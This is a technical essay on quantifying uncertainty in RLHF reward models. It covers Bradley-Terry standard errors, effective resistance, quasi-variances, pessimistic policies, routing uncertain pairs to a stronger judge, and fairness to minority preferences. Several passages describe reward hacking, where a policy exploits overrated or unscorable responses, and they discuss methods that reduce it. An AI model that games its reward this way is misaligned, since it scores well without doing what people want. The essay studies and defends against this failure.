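*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically unresolved" if the interval for their difference contains zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same test to the rewards of two answers. By this test, the order of A and B is unresolved, but A lies 3.9 standard errors above C and B lies 3.3 above it. The 12–10 split therefore justifies abstaining on the order of A and B, while both states still rank clearly above C.

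Margins are easier to estimate when labels split evenly, as we saw from the Fisher information. If all 71 labels among A, B and C had split evenly, the standard error of A's margin over C would have been 0.32 instead of 0.40.

The premise has better support when a state's splits are inconsistent with each other. Suppose labellers split evenly between a new state, F, and A, and also between F and C, although they prefer A to C 83% of the time. No score for F can fit both splits. With equally many labels on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model puts F halfway between A and C. It then predicts preference rates of 61% for A over F, 61% for F over C, and 71% for A over C. People may be judging F by different standards, or they may be unable to compare it with the others. Either way, F's score is a poor summary of the labels, and as with the preference cycle, its standard error would not show this.

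### A standard error needs a reference

An estimator can measure a single state's uncertainty only if that uncertainty is well defined. In the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a state's standard error depends on where we set the zero point of the scale.

| State | Measured from C | Measured from A | Measured from the average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.22 |
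| B | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A's score has a standard error of 0.40 when measured from C and zero when measured from A. The labels, predictions and margins are the same in every column. A rule that withholds any score with a standard error above 0.3 would withhold A's score in the first column and no scores in the last.

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* describes a survey at Carnegie Mellon University in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The software used "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data, although only 8 comparisons had involved it. Every other activity then had a very wide interval, while "Virtual Meeting" had none. Setting the average score to zero instead gave "Virtual Meeting" a wide interval and most other activities fairly narrow ones. The paper recommends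 this convention and proves that it minimizes the sum of the scores' variances.

Even with a good convention, the standard errors of two scores don't determine the standard error of their margin. The overlap test in *RewardUQ* in effect adds the two standard errors. If we measure scores relative to B, the standard errors of A and C add up to 0.80, twice the actual standard error of their margin.

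### Paths in the comparison graph

The variance of the margin between two states depends on the paths that connect them in the comparison graph. We can treat each labelled pair as an electrical resistor with resistance 1/[n·p(1 − p)], where n is the number of labels and p is the choice probability, so a pair with more labels has less resistance. The variance of the margin is then the *effective resistance* between the two states, which is the resistance of the whole network measured from one to the other.

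For A and C, the direct labels have a resistance of 0.242. The path through B has 0.183 from A to B and 0.313 from B to C, or 0.496 in total. Two parallel paths have a combined resistance of

1 / (1/0.242 + 1/0.496) = 0.162,

and its square root is the standard error of 0.40. If A and C had only the path through B, their standard error would be 0.70.

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) uses a related model with normally distributed errors to explain two properties of effective resistance. If only one path connects two states, the resistances along it add up, so uncertainty grows with distance. Adding a comparison never increases the resistance between any two states. The paper also warns that the distribution of the estimates changes when earlier answers determine which pairs people compare next, as in active learning.

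*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) showed that estimation error scales with graph resistance. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) proposed measuring errors pair by pair, partly to distinguish states that are close together in the graph from those that are far apart.

The most recent result covers graphs in which some states have far more comparisons than others. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error of every margin at once. With n states whose true scores stay within a fixed range, the error is with high probability at most a constant times

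√(R·log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

Here R is the effective resistance between the two states and λ₂ is the Fiedler value of the graph, which must grow faster than (log n)². For a pair chosen in advance, they also prove that the estimated margin is approximately normal, with variance R, if λ₂²·R grows faster than (log n)⁴. This justifies an ordinary confidence interval for that pair, even if the condition fails for other pairs. The result doesn't directly cover a trainer who uses the scores to pick the two highest states and then tests that pair.

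The λ₂ term matters because a margin can have a small standard error and still be badly wrong. Suppose labellers compare X and Y once each with 900 other responses. The true scores are ln 2 for X, −ln 2 for Y and 0 for the rest, so X's true margin over Y is 1.39. On average, 400 of the others lose to X and beat Y, while 100 do the reverse. The remaining 400 either beat both or lose to both, so their fitted scores are infinite and they don't affect the fitted margin.

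Among the 500 that count, X wins 80% of its comparisons and Y wins 20%. The best fit puts X 1.39 above these responses and Y 1.39 below them, so the estimated margin is 2.77, double the true value, with a standard error of only 0.16. With 9,000 other responses, the standard error would fall to 0.05, but the estimate would still be 2.77. The estimate is biased because each of the other responses has only two labels, too few to estimate its own score.

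### Quasi-variances as a partial remedy

Statisticians face the same reference problem whenever they compare categories. *QV Calculator* (Firth, 1998) describes a remedy from Ridout's 1989 work. It gives each category a *quasi-variance*, chosen so that the variance of the difference between any two categories is approximately the sum of their quasi-variances. The calculator minimises relative errors, so it approximates small variances as well as large ones.

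One of Firth's examples compares damage rates for five types of ship. The estimated difference from the first type has a standard error of 0.23 for the second type and 0.43 for the third. Treating these two estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.49 for the difference between the second and third types. The correct value is 0.39, which the quasi-variances also give.

With three states, quasi-variances can match all three pairwise variances exactly. They are 0.060 for A, 0.078 for B and 0.102 for C. The values for A and C add up to 0.162, the variance of A over C. By this measure, A's score is the most certain and C's the least, and no state has to be chosen as the reference.

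Han and colleagues' analysis helps explain when this works for larger graphs. If labellers compare each pair at most once and the graph is well connected, the effective resistance between two states, before weighting by p(1 − p), is close to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of comparisons involving each state. When choice probabilities are near one half, the variance of the margin is about four times this sum. A state with 100 comparisons then adds about 0.04 to the variance of any margin that includes it, and a state with 25 about 0.16.

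Quasi-variances fail when the graph consists of groups with few links between them. Suppose a trainer has two responses to each of two prompts, with many labels comparing responses to the same prompt but few comparing responses across prompts. The variance of the difference between two scores is 0.1 within each prompt and averages 1.1 across prompts. The four quasi-variances would have to add up to 0.2 to match the variances within prompts, but to 2.2 to match those across prompts. A single number per response cannot represent a score that is precise relative to one response and imprecise relative to another.

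### Is a wrong score worse than none?

The strongest support for this premise comes from optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a system trained on a reward model seeks out the highest-scoring responses, which may be the ones the model overrates most. Accuracy on an average response therefore gives little assurance about the responses the system seeks out. Suppose ten responses are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by 0.62 on average, rising to 1.00 with 100 responses.

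Whether it is better to withhold a score depends on what the system does without it. Suppose the system has to choose among A, B and C, and it has withheld the scores of A and B because their labels split. It will choose C, the only one with a score, although labellers clearly preferred both A and B. Choosing the wrong one of A and B would have lost about 0.18 in score, while choosing C loses at least 1.39.

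The argument therefore fails for A and B even if a wrong score is usually worse than no score. Their labels support abstaining only on the pair.

### Grounds for withholding a score

Abstaining on a state is coherent when the labels don't determine how it compares with the states or standards that matter for a decision. This can happen in four ways.

**No path to the reference.** E has no labels, so its margin over every other state has infinite variance. A state with many labels can also lack a path. If labellers had compared E 1,000 times with a new state, G, and never compared either with A, B or C, we would know E's margin over G precisely but not whether E is better than C. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* recommends analysing such disconnected groups separately. A system could then report E's score relative to G but withhold its score relative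 to the other states.

A path may also be too long to be useful. A chain of ten pairs, each with 22 evenly split labels, has a total resistance of 1.82, so the margin between its ends has a standard error of 1.35.

A neural reward model can connect states through shared features even if the graph has no path between them. Suppose E differs from A only in the number of correct facts, and thousands of labels on other responses show how much people value correct facts. E's score may then be reliable even if E has no labels. This assumes the features include everything labellers would care about in E. If E contains a kind of error absent from the training data, the assumption fails and E has no reliable connection to A.

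**The state has only a few labels, and they all agree.** D beat C three times out of three. The exact 95% interval for its choice probability runs from 29% to 100%, so its margin over C could be anything above −0.88. *Evaluation of the Addition of Firth’s Penalty Term to the Bradley-Terry Likelihood* (Meyvisch, 2016) compares results for a large population of table-tennis players with and without Firth’s penalty, which keeps estimates finite. For D, that penalty amounts to the half-win correction described earlier, which gave a margin of 1.95. The standard error is still about 1.75, so the penalty produces a usable number but adds no evidence about D.

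Unanimity alone is not a reason to abstain. Six straight wins over C would put D above C with 95% confidence. About 20 would put D above A, if A's margin over C is known and the Bradley-Terry model holds. After 300, D's margin over C would be at least 4.39 at the same confidence level. D's exact score would still be unknown, but a system that only needs to choose the best response would have no reason to withhold D.

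Abstaining is justified when the interval is wide enough to include a threshold that matters for the decision. Suppose C is the current standard answer and a company will replace it only with a response whose margin over C is at least 1, meaning that people prefer the new response about 73% of the time. A's interval runs from 0.78 to 2.36, so we can't say with 95% confidence that A qualifies. If the threshold were 0.5, A would clearly qualify on the same labels.

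The decision also depends on how bad abstaining is compared with a wrong decision. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, there is an 8% chance that A falls short of the threshold of 1. By Chow's rule, the company should then abstain if abstaining is less than 8% as bad as a wrong decision. If the estimate stayed the same, about twice as many labels on every pair would exclude 1 from the interval.

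The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so the company has to define the threshold relative to a state or some other fixed standard, such as the anchor labels discussed earlier.

**Incomparability with most alternatives.** In the example of F, labellers had to pick a winner. If they could answer "can't compare", they might do so in three-quarters of F's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' method would drop those answers and fit F's score to the rest. With enough labels, the score would become precise, but it would describe only the minority of comparisons in which labellers felt able to choose.

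No score can represent F's position correctly. Because A's score is higher than C's, any score we give F will be above C's, below A's, or both. A system could refuse to rank pairs with small margins, but A and C are 1.57 apart. Leaving F unranked against both would take a threshold of at least 0.78, which would also leave unranked some ordinary pairs that labellers can compare. Withholding F's score is simpler and loses little if F is incomparable with almost everything. If F is incomparable with only one state, the system should abstain on that pair alone.

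Whether there are too many incomparable pairs depends on which choices the system will face. A trainer can't detect an excess from two-way labels alone.

### Precise estimates of a divided public

Some people may want a system to withhold a score for ethical reasons even when the estimate is precise. Suppose 10,000 people compare two responses that take opposite sides on a contested moral question, 60% prefer the first, and nearly everyone gives the same answer when asked again. The first response's margin is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.02. More labels would barely change this estimate, so there is no statistical reason to abstain.

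The ethical concern arises when a trainer optimises this score. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the exact solution of the PPO objective gives the majority's response 98% of the time, so a view that 40% of people hold would almost disappear from the system's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that combining everyone's preferences into one reward can systematically favour majority groups.

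Abstaining is only one way to avoid this result. With β = 1 and the same score, the system would give the two responses 60% and 40% of the time, matching the public's division. The system could also learn separate scores for different groups or individuals. The survey lists average, subgroup, personalised and robust scores as possible targets, and argues that choosing among them is the central statistical challenge. To study differences between groups and individuals, it recommends datasets such as PRISM, which records background information about 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

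Abstaining is not neutral either. If the trainer withholds both scores, the starting model's tendencies determine which response users see, and those tendencies may favour one side more strongly than the public does.

The percentages also can't show which disagreements justify abstaining. A 60–40 split over a moral question produces the same score and standard error as a 60–40 split over a false medical claim, but withholding the score in the medical case would protect the false claim. The argument for abstaining therefore needs a further premise, that the system should not take sides on the question, and people have to defend that premise on moral or political grounds.

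A precise estimate may also come from labellers who don't represent the system's users. Suppose 80% of the labellers come from a group in which 70% prefer the first response, and the other 20% come from a group in which only 20% prefer it. The pooled preference is 60%. If the users are divided equally between the groups, only 45% of them prefer the first response, so most prefer the second. The standard error of 0.02 doesn't account for this difference. If the trainer knows who the labellers and users are, reweighting the labels is better than withholding the score. Withholding it is more defensible when nobody knows whom the labels represent.

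## What happens when a system acts on its abstentions

A reward model can abstain from giving a score, but policy training has to continue. Whatever the trainer substitutes for the missing score acts as a reward and changes which states the policy produces.

### Replacing a missing score

The simplest substitute for a missing score is a fixed value. Suppose a trainer centres the scores of A, B and C on zero, which changes them from 3.18, 3.00 and 1.61 to 0.58, 0.40 and −0.99, and gives the unscored state E a reward of 0. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the exact solution of the PPO objective multiplies the starting odds of E over C by about 19,000 and divides the odds of E over A by about 340. Without the centring, a reward of 0 would put E far below all three.

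Discarding the sample also affects training. Some training methods reward a response by how far its score exceeds the average for the other responses to the same prompt. With these methods, leaving out an unscored response has roughly the same effect as giving it the others' average score.

Research on language models that answer "I don't know" shows that a fixed reward for abstaining can strongly influence a policy. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 0.5. With an abstention reward of 0.4, the threshold would rise to 0.7. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to control how often a model abstains, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To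 Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate abstention rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

In those systems the policy abstains from answering, which is usually harmless. When the reward model abstains from scoring and the system substitutes a high fixed reward, the policy is rewarded for any response the reward model can't score, such as one in a strange format.

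| Substitute for the score | Training favours | Training discourages |
|---|---|---|
| High fixed value | Responses the reward model can't score | Ordinary responses with lower scores |
| Low fixed value | Familiar responses | Anything unscored, good or bad |
| Lower confidence bound | High scores backed by many labels | States with few relevant labels |
| Stronger judge | Whatever the judge prefers | Whatever the judge rejects |
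| Human answer | What the people asked prefer | What they reject |

### Why converging scores can produce a bad policy

A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the score. The main theoretical argument for this kind of pessimism comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which proves that fitted scores can converge while a policy that maximises them keeps failing.

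The paper's example has four states with two features each. A state's score is u times its first feature plus w times its second, and the true values are u = −1 and w = 0.1.

| State | Features | True score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1, 1 | −0.9 | Thousands against L |
| L | 1, 0 | −1.0 | Thousands against K, one against M |
| M | 0, 0 | 0 | One against L |
| N | 0, 1 | 0.1 | None |

The comparisons of K with L determine w precisely but give no information about u, because both states have the same first feature. Only the single comparison of L with M gives information about u, and L has a 27% chance of winning it. If L wins, the fitted u is positive, so K scores above N, the best state. The policy then chooses K or L and loses at least 1.0 compared with N. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27, however many times labellers compare K with L. The published theorem gives a weaker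 lower bound of 0.1.

The scores still converge in Zhu and colleagues' sense, which averages the squared errors of the margins over all the labels. If the fitted margin of L over M is 1 instead of −1, the squared error is 4, but across 1,000 labels it adds only 0.004 to the average. The policy fails because it relies on that one margin, which has little effect on the average.

The pessimistic version keeps every pair of values for u and w consistent with the labels. It scores each state by its worst margin over a reference state and picks the state with the highest score. With M as the reference, K and L score poorly because u might be negative. N depends only on w, so with enough labels its worst margin is close to 0.1 and the policy chooses it, although nobody has compared N with another state.

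Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times

√(d/n) × coverage factor,

where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. The coverage factor is small if the labels determine the best policy's margin over the reference well. When it stays fixed, quadrupling the labels halves the bound, and no other method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant. If the labels cover the best policy poorly, the same guarantee applies to any other policy that they cover well.

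The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that scores are linear in known features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not run directly on a neural network. They suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### How the reference changes the ranking

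A penalty of one standard error gives A, B and C these values, depending on the state from which we measure:

| Reference | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.55 | −1.97 | A |
| B | −0.19 | 0 | −1.81 | B |
| C | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0 | A |
| Average of the three | 0.37 | 0.17 | −1.23 | A |

Whichever of A and B we use as the reference ranks above the other. The reference receives no uncertainty penalty because it has no uncertainty relative to itself. When B is the reference, A's lead of 0.18 is smaller than its standard error of 0.37, and the penalty puts A below B.

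The choice of reference can change which of two states ranks higher only if the margin between them is no more than one standard error of that margin. This is because the two states' own standard errors, measured from any common reference, differ by at most that amount. The labels don't resolve the order of such pairs, so a system could have abstained on them. A pessimistic system decides some of them in favour of the reference.

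This rule is reasonable when the reference is the answer a system already gives, since it then means keeping the current answer unless another is clearly better. It is hard to defend when the reference is just the first response in a file.

Zhu and colleagues include the reference in their algorithm and suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data. In the running example this would be C, which appears in 52 comparisons, compared with 51 for A and 42 for B. But the rule fails in their four-state example, where L appears in every comparison. With L as the reference, K has a small but reliable lead, while N's lead depends on u, which a single label can't determine. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses K or L every time, whereas ordinary fitting did so only 27% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the labels cover N's margin over L very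 poorly.

For language models, the starting model's responses are a more natural reference. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a reference vector to its penalty to better capture how far a response's features deviate from those of the model before reinforcement learning.

The strength of the penalty also needs a justification. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from the PPO objective. They replace an uncertain reward r by

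−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards. A large β gives the mean reward and a β near zero gives the worst case, so the formula includes two common ways of combining an ensemble. If r is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, it equals μ − s²/(2β). Measured from B, A's value is 0.11 at β = 1 and −0.51 at β = 0.1. Loosening the penalty that ties a policy to its starting model therefore calls for more caution about uncertain scores, enough here to put B first.

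### Steering a policy away from uncertain states

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, tested a cautious policy in simulated mazes and robots. Their method, UA-PbRL, works in three steps:

1. For each stretch of behaviour, a network estimates a distribution for its chance of beating an average one. More comparisons make the distribution narrower.
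2. A reward model learns a mean and a standard deviation for every step, using these distributions as a prior on the Bradley-Terry scores.
3. The policy maximises the average of the worst 10% of its predicted returns instead of the average of all of them.

The researchers built uncertain regions into the environments by adding random noise to the agent's movements there. Paths through a noisy region varied more, so simulated labellers compared each path less often. The table compares the results of standard preference learning and UA-PbRL, averaged over four training runs.

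| Task | Mean reward | Worst 10% of episodes | Steps in the noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 30.8 → 32.6 | −60.0 → −16.6 | 273 → 86 |
| Maze 2 | 63.2 → 65.4 | 42.3 → 53.1 | 121 → 5 |
| Maze 3 | 64.2 → 70.3 | 22.7 → 48.9 | 71 → 28 |
| Ant robot | −1,815 → −1,896 | −3,092 → −2,215 | 58 → 22 |
| Swimmer robot | −2,822 → −2,913 | −4,513 → −3,498 | 333 → 114 |

UA-PbRL avoided the noisy regions and improved the worst episodes, but it lowered mean reward for both robots. When the researchers maximised average return for the ant and kept the rest of the method the same, mean reward rose to −1,768 and the steps in the noisy region rose to 53.

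The design of these environments favours caution, because the regions with few comparisons were also the dangerous ones. The noise remained during testing, so a risk-averse policy might avoid these regions even if every reward were known. The researchers also ran four tests using public human labels for two other simulated robots. Mean reward rose in three and stayed about the same in the fourth, but they had again added random penalties for high speeds or large tilts.

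In the language-model test, GPT-4o compared the trained models with their starting models on 280 prompts about harmful topics. Models trained with UA-PbRL won 61.1% of the comparisons at 1.1 billion parameters and 65.7% at 8 billion, while those given ordinary training won 53.2% and 59.3%. Another method that learns reward distributions won 60.7% and 62.9%, so its difference from UA-PbRL could be due to chance.

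A 2026 successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces a reward when an ensemble disagrees or annotators' reward estimates vary. In small grid worlds, it reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, where an agent scores highly without doing what people wanted. If the discount multiplies the score, the zero point must be chosen carefully, because shrinking a negative score raises it. For example, halving C's centred score from −0.99 to −0.49 makes C more attractive.

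### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A trainer can also get a better judgement instead of penalising an uncertain one. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads two responses together and predicts the margin between them, which avoids the arbitrary constant in single scores. The model also estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If this distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

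The router sends pairs to the judge based only on estimation uncertainty, because a judge will probably help little when people simply disagree. A comparison router sent the same number of random pairs to the judge, to test whether the choice of pairs mattered.

| Test set | Pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s / 208 s |
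| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s / 541 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s / 1,093 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s / 2,615 s |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, a set designed to expose biases towards style. Sending every pair to the judge raised these to 92.3% and 88.1%, but took about ten times as long. The judge needed longer to reason about uncertain pairs than random ones, but on RewardBench the router still did as well in 245 seconds as random selection did in 541.

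The gains in policy training were smaller. The team generated four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts and compared them in pairs. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons without a judge, 29.8% when the judge saw the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when it saw a similar share of random pairs. But when the judge saw a random 6.4% of pairs, the policy won 26.5%, less than with no judge. Training runs may vary by more than a point or two, and the paper does not report how much these results vary between runs.

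The router also gives the judge's verdicts great weight. It treats a tie as a margin of zero and any preference as nearly certain. If "nearly certain" means 99%, a verdict for A over B would raise the margin from 0.18 to 4.6. The policy then learns most strongly from the judge's preferences on the pairs where the reward model has the least evidence about human preferences. Asking the judge for a probability would reduce this effect if its probabilities matched those of the labellers.

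*ReDAct* (2026) applies the same idea to actions. When a small model is uncertain about an agent's next step, a larger model chooses it.

### Asking people

Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators in future, which would also add labels for the policy's current responses. Annotators usually answer too late for the update that needed the score, so the trainer still has to choose a temporary substitute score.

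People may also need help to give a useful answer. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies the features that its teacher neglected. A person teaching it to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to someone nearby. The robot discards what it inferred about that distance, shows the person two movements that differ in it, and tells them to focus on it. In simulation, discarding the unreliable inferences improved on a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, discarding these inferences and telling people what to focus on each helped, and the two worked better together.

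The method assumes that people judge only the feature named in the explanation. If they also consider the laptop, the robot will attribute part of their preference to the wrong feature. The method also needs a list of candidate features, so the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

Other attempts to choose pairs by uncertainty have failed. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that labelling the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most was no better than labelling random pairs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports a negative result for choosing by disagreement, though from only three random seeds. These results are compatible with the routing experiment because a router uses the judge's answer immediately for the pair in question, whereas a new training label helps only if it improves the scores of other pairs.

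### Confident errors

Optimisation may move towards states that the reward model confidently overrates. An uncertainty penalty would even encourage this, because it lowers the scores of uncertain states and leaves these unchanged.

The evidence supports this objection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that ensemble members share some failures even when their pretraining differed. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses, the top one was overrated by 1.00 on average. If all members share half of the error variance, averaging many of them cannot reduce this below 0.71. Disagreement among the members doesn't reveal the remaining error, because they all share it.

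The router also missed errors of this kind. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.3% when the router sent 44% of the benchmark's pairs to the judge. The judge alone reached 78.9%, so the remaining gap of nearly 14 points came from pairs the reward model was confident about.

Abstention can't catch errors made with high confidence, but a trainer can estimate how common they are by having a judge or people check a random sample of responses with high, confident scores. Keeping the policy close to its starting model also limits how far it can exploit these errors.

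### Good states with few labels

A pessimistic system can reject a state that is rare but excellent. With the half-win correction, D's margin over C is 1.95, with a standard error of about 1.75. Its lower bound is 0.20, well below A's 1.17, so the system chooses A. If D's true margin is 1.95, choosing A loses 0.38. If D's true margin is at the bottom of its 95% interval, −0.88, choosing D would have lost 2.45.

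UA-PbRL overrode the labels in a similar way. In the mazes, the simulated labellers favoured paths through the noisy region 60% of the time, but the policy mostly avoided that region. In the language-model test, the researchers had selected data with more safe responses than harmful ones, so avoiding rare responses also meant avoiding harmful ones. If careful refusals had been rare, the same caution could have discouraged them.

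The loss becomes permanent if the system never learns about the states it avoids. Zhu and colleagues point out that their analysis also identifies the most useful comparisons, which are those whose feature differences the existing labels cover poorly. A trainer can therefore avoid using D while asking people about it. If D kept winning seven-eighths of its comparisons with C, a total of about 15 labels would raise its lower bound above A's.

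### Minority preferences

A system may also abstain mainly on responses that minorities prefer. Suppose two groups use a system for different kinds of request, and in each group 62% of people prefer a new response to the current one. The larger group has supplied 106 labels on its response and the smaller group 12. The margin is 0.5 for both, but the standard errors are 0.2 and 0.6. A penalty of one standard error gives lower bounds of 0.3 and −0.1, so only the larger group gets the new response.

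There is little direct evidence of how common this is, because the UA-PbRL and routing results are not broken down by labeller group. Sun and colleagues found higher uncertainty for responses in Chinese and Japanese than for familiar chat data, as we would expect when some users supply few labels. The remedy in such cases is to collect more labels from the smaller group. A language-model judge is a poor replacement for those labels unless someone has checked its verdicts against that group's preferences.

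If the groups instead disagree about the same responses, a penalty for estimation uncertainty will nearly vanish as labels accumulate, and the majority will prevail. A penalty for disagreement among annotators lowers the reward of any contested response, including one that a minority badly needs. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble whose members represent different people lets a small group block a response that most people like.
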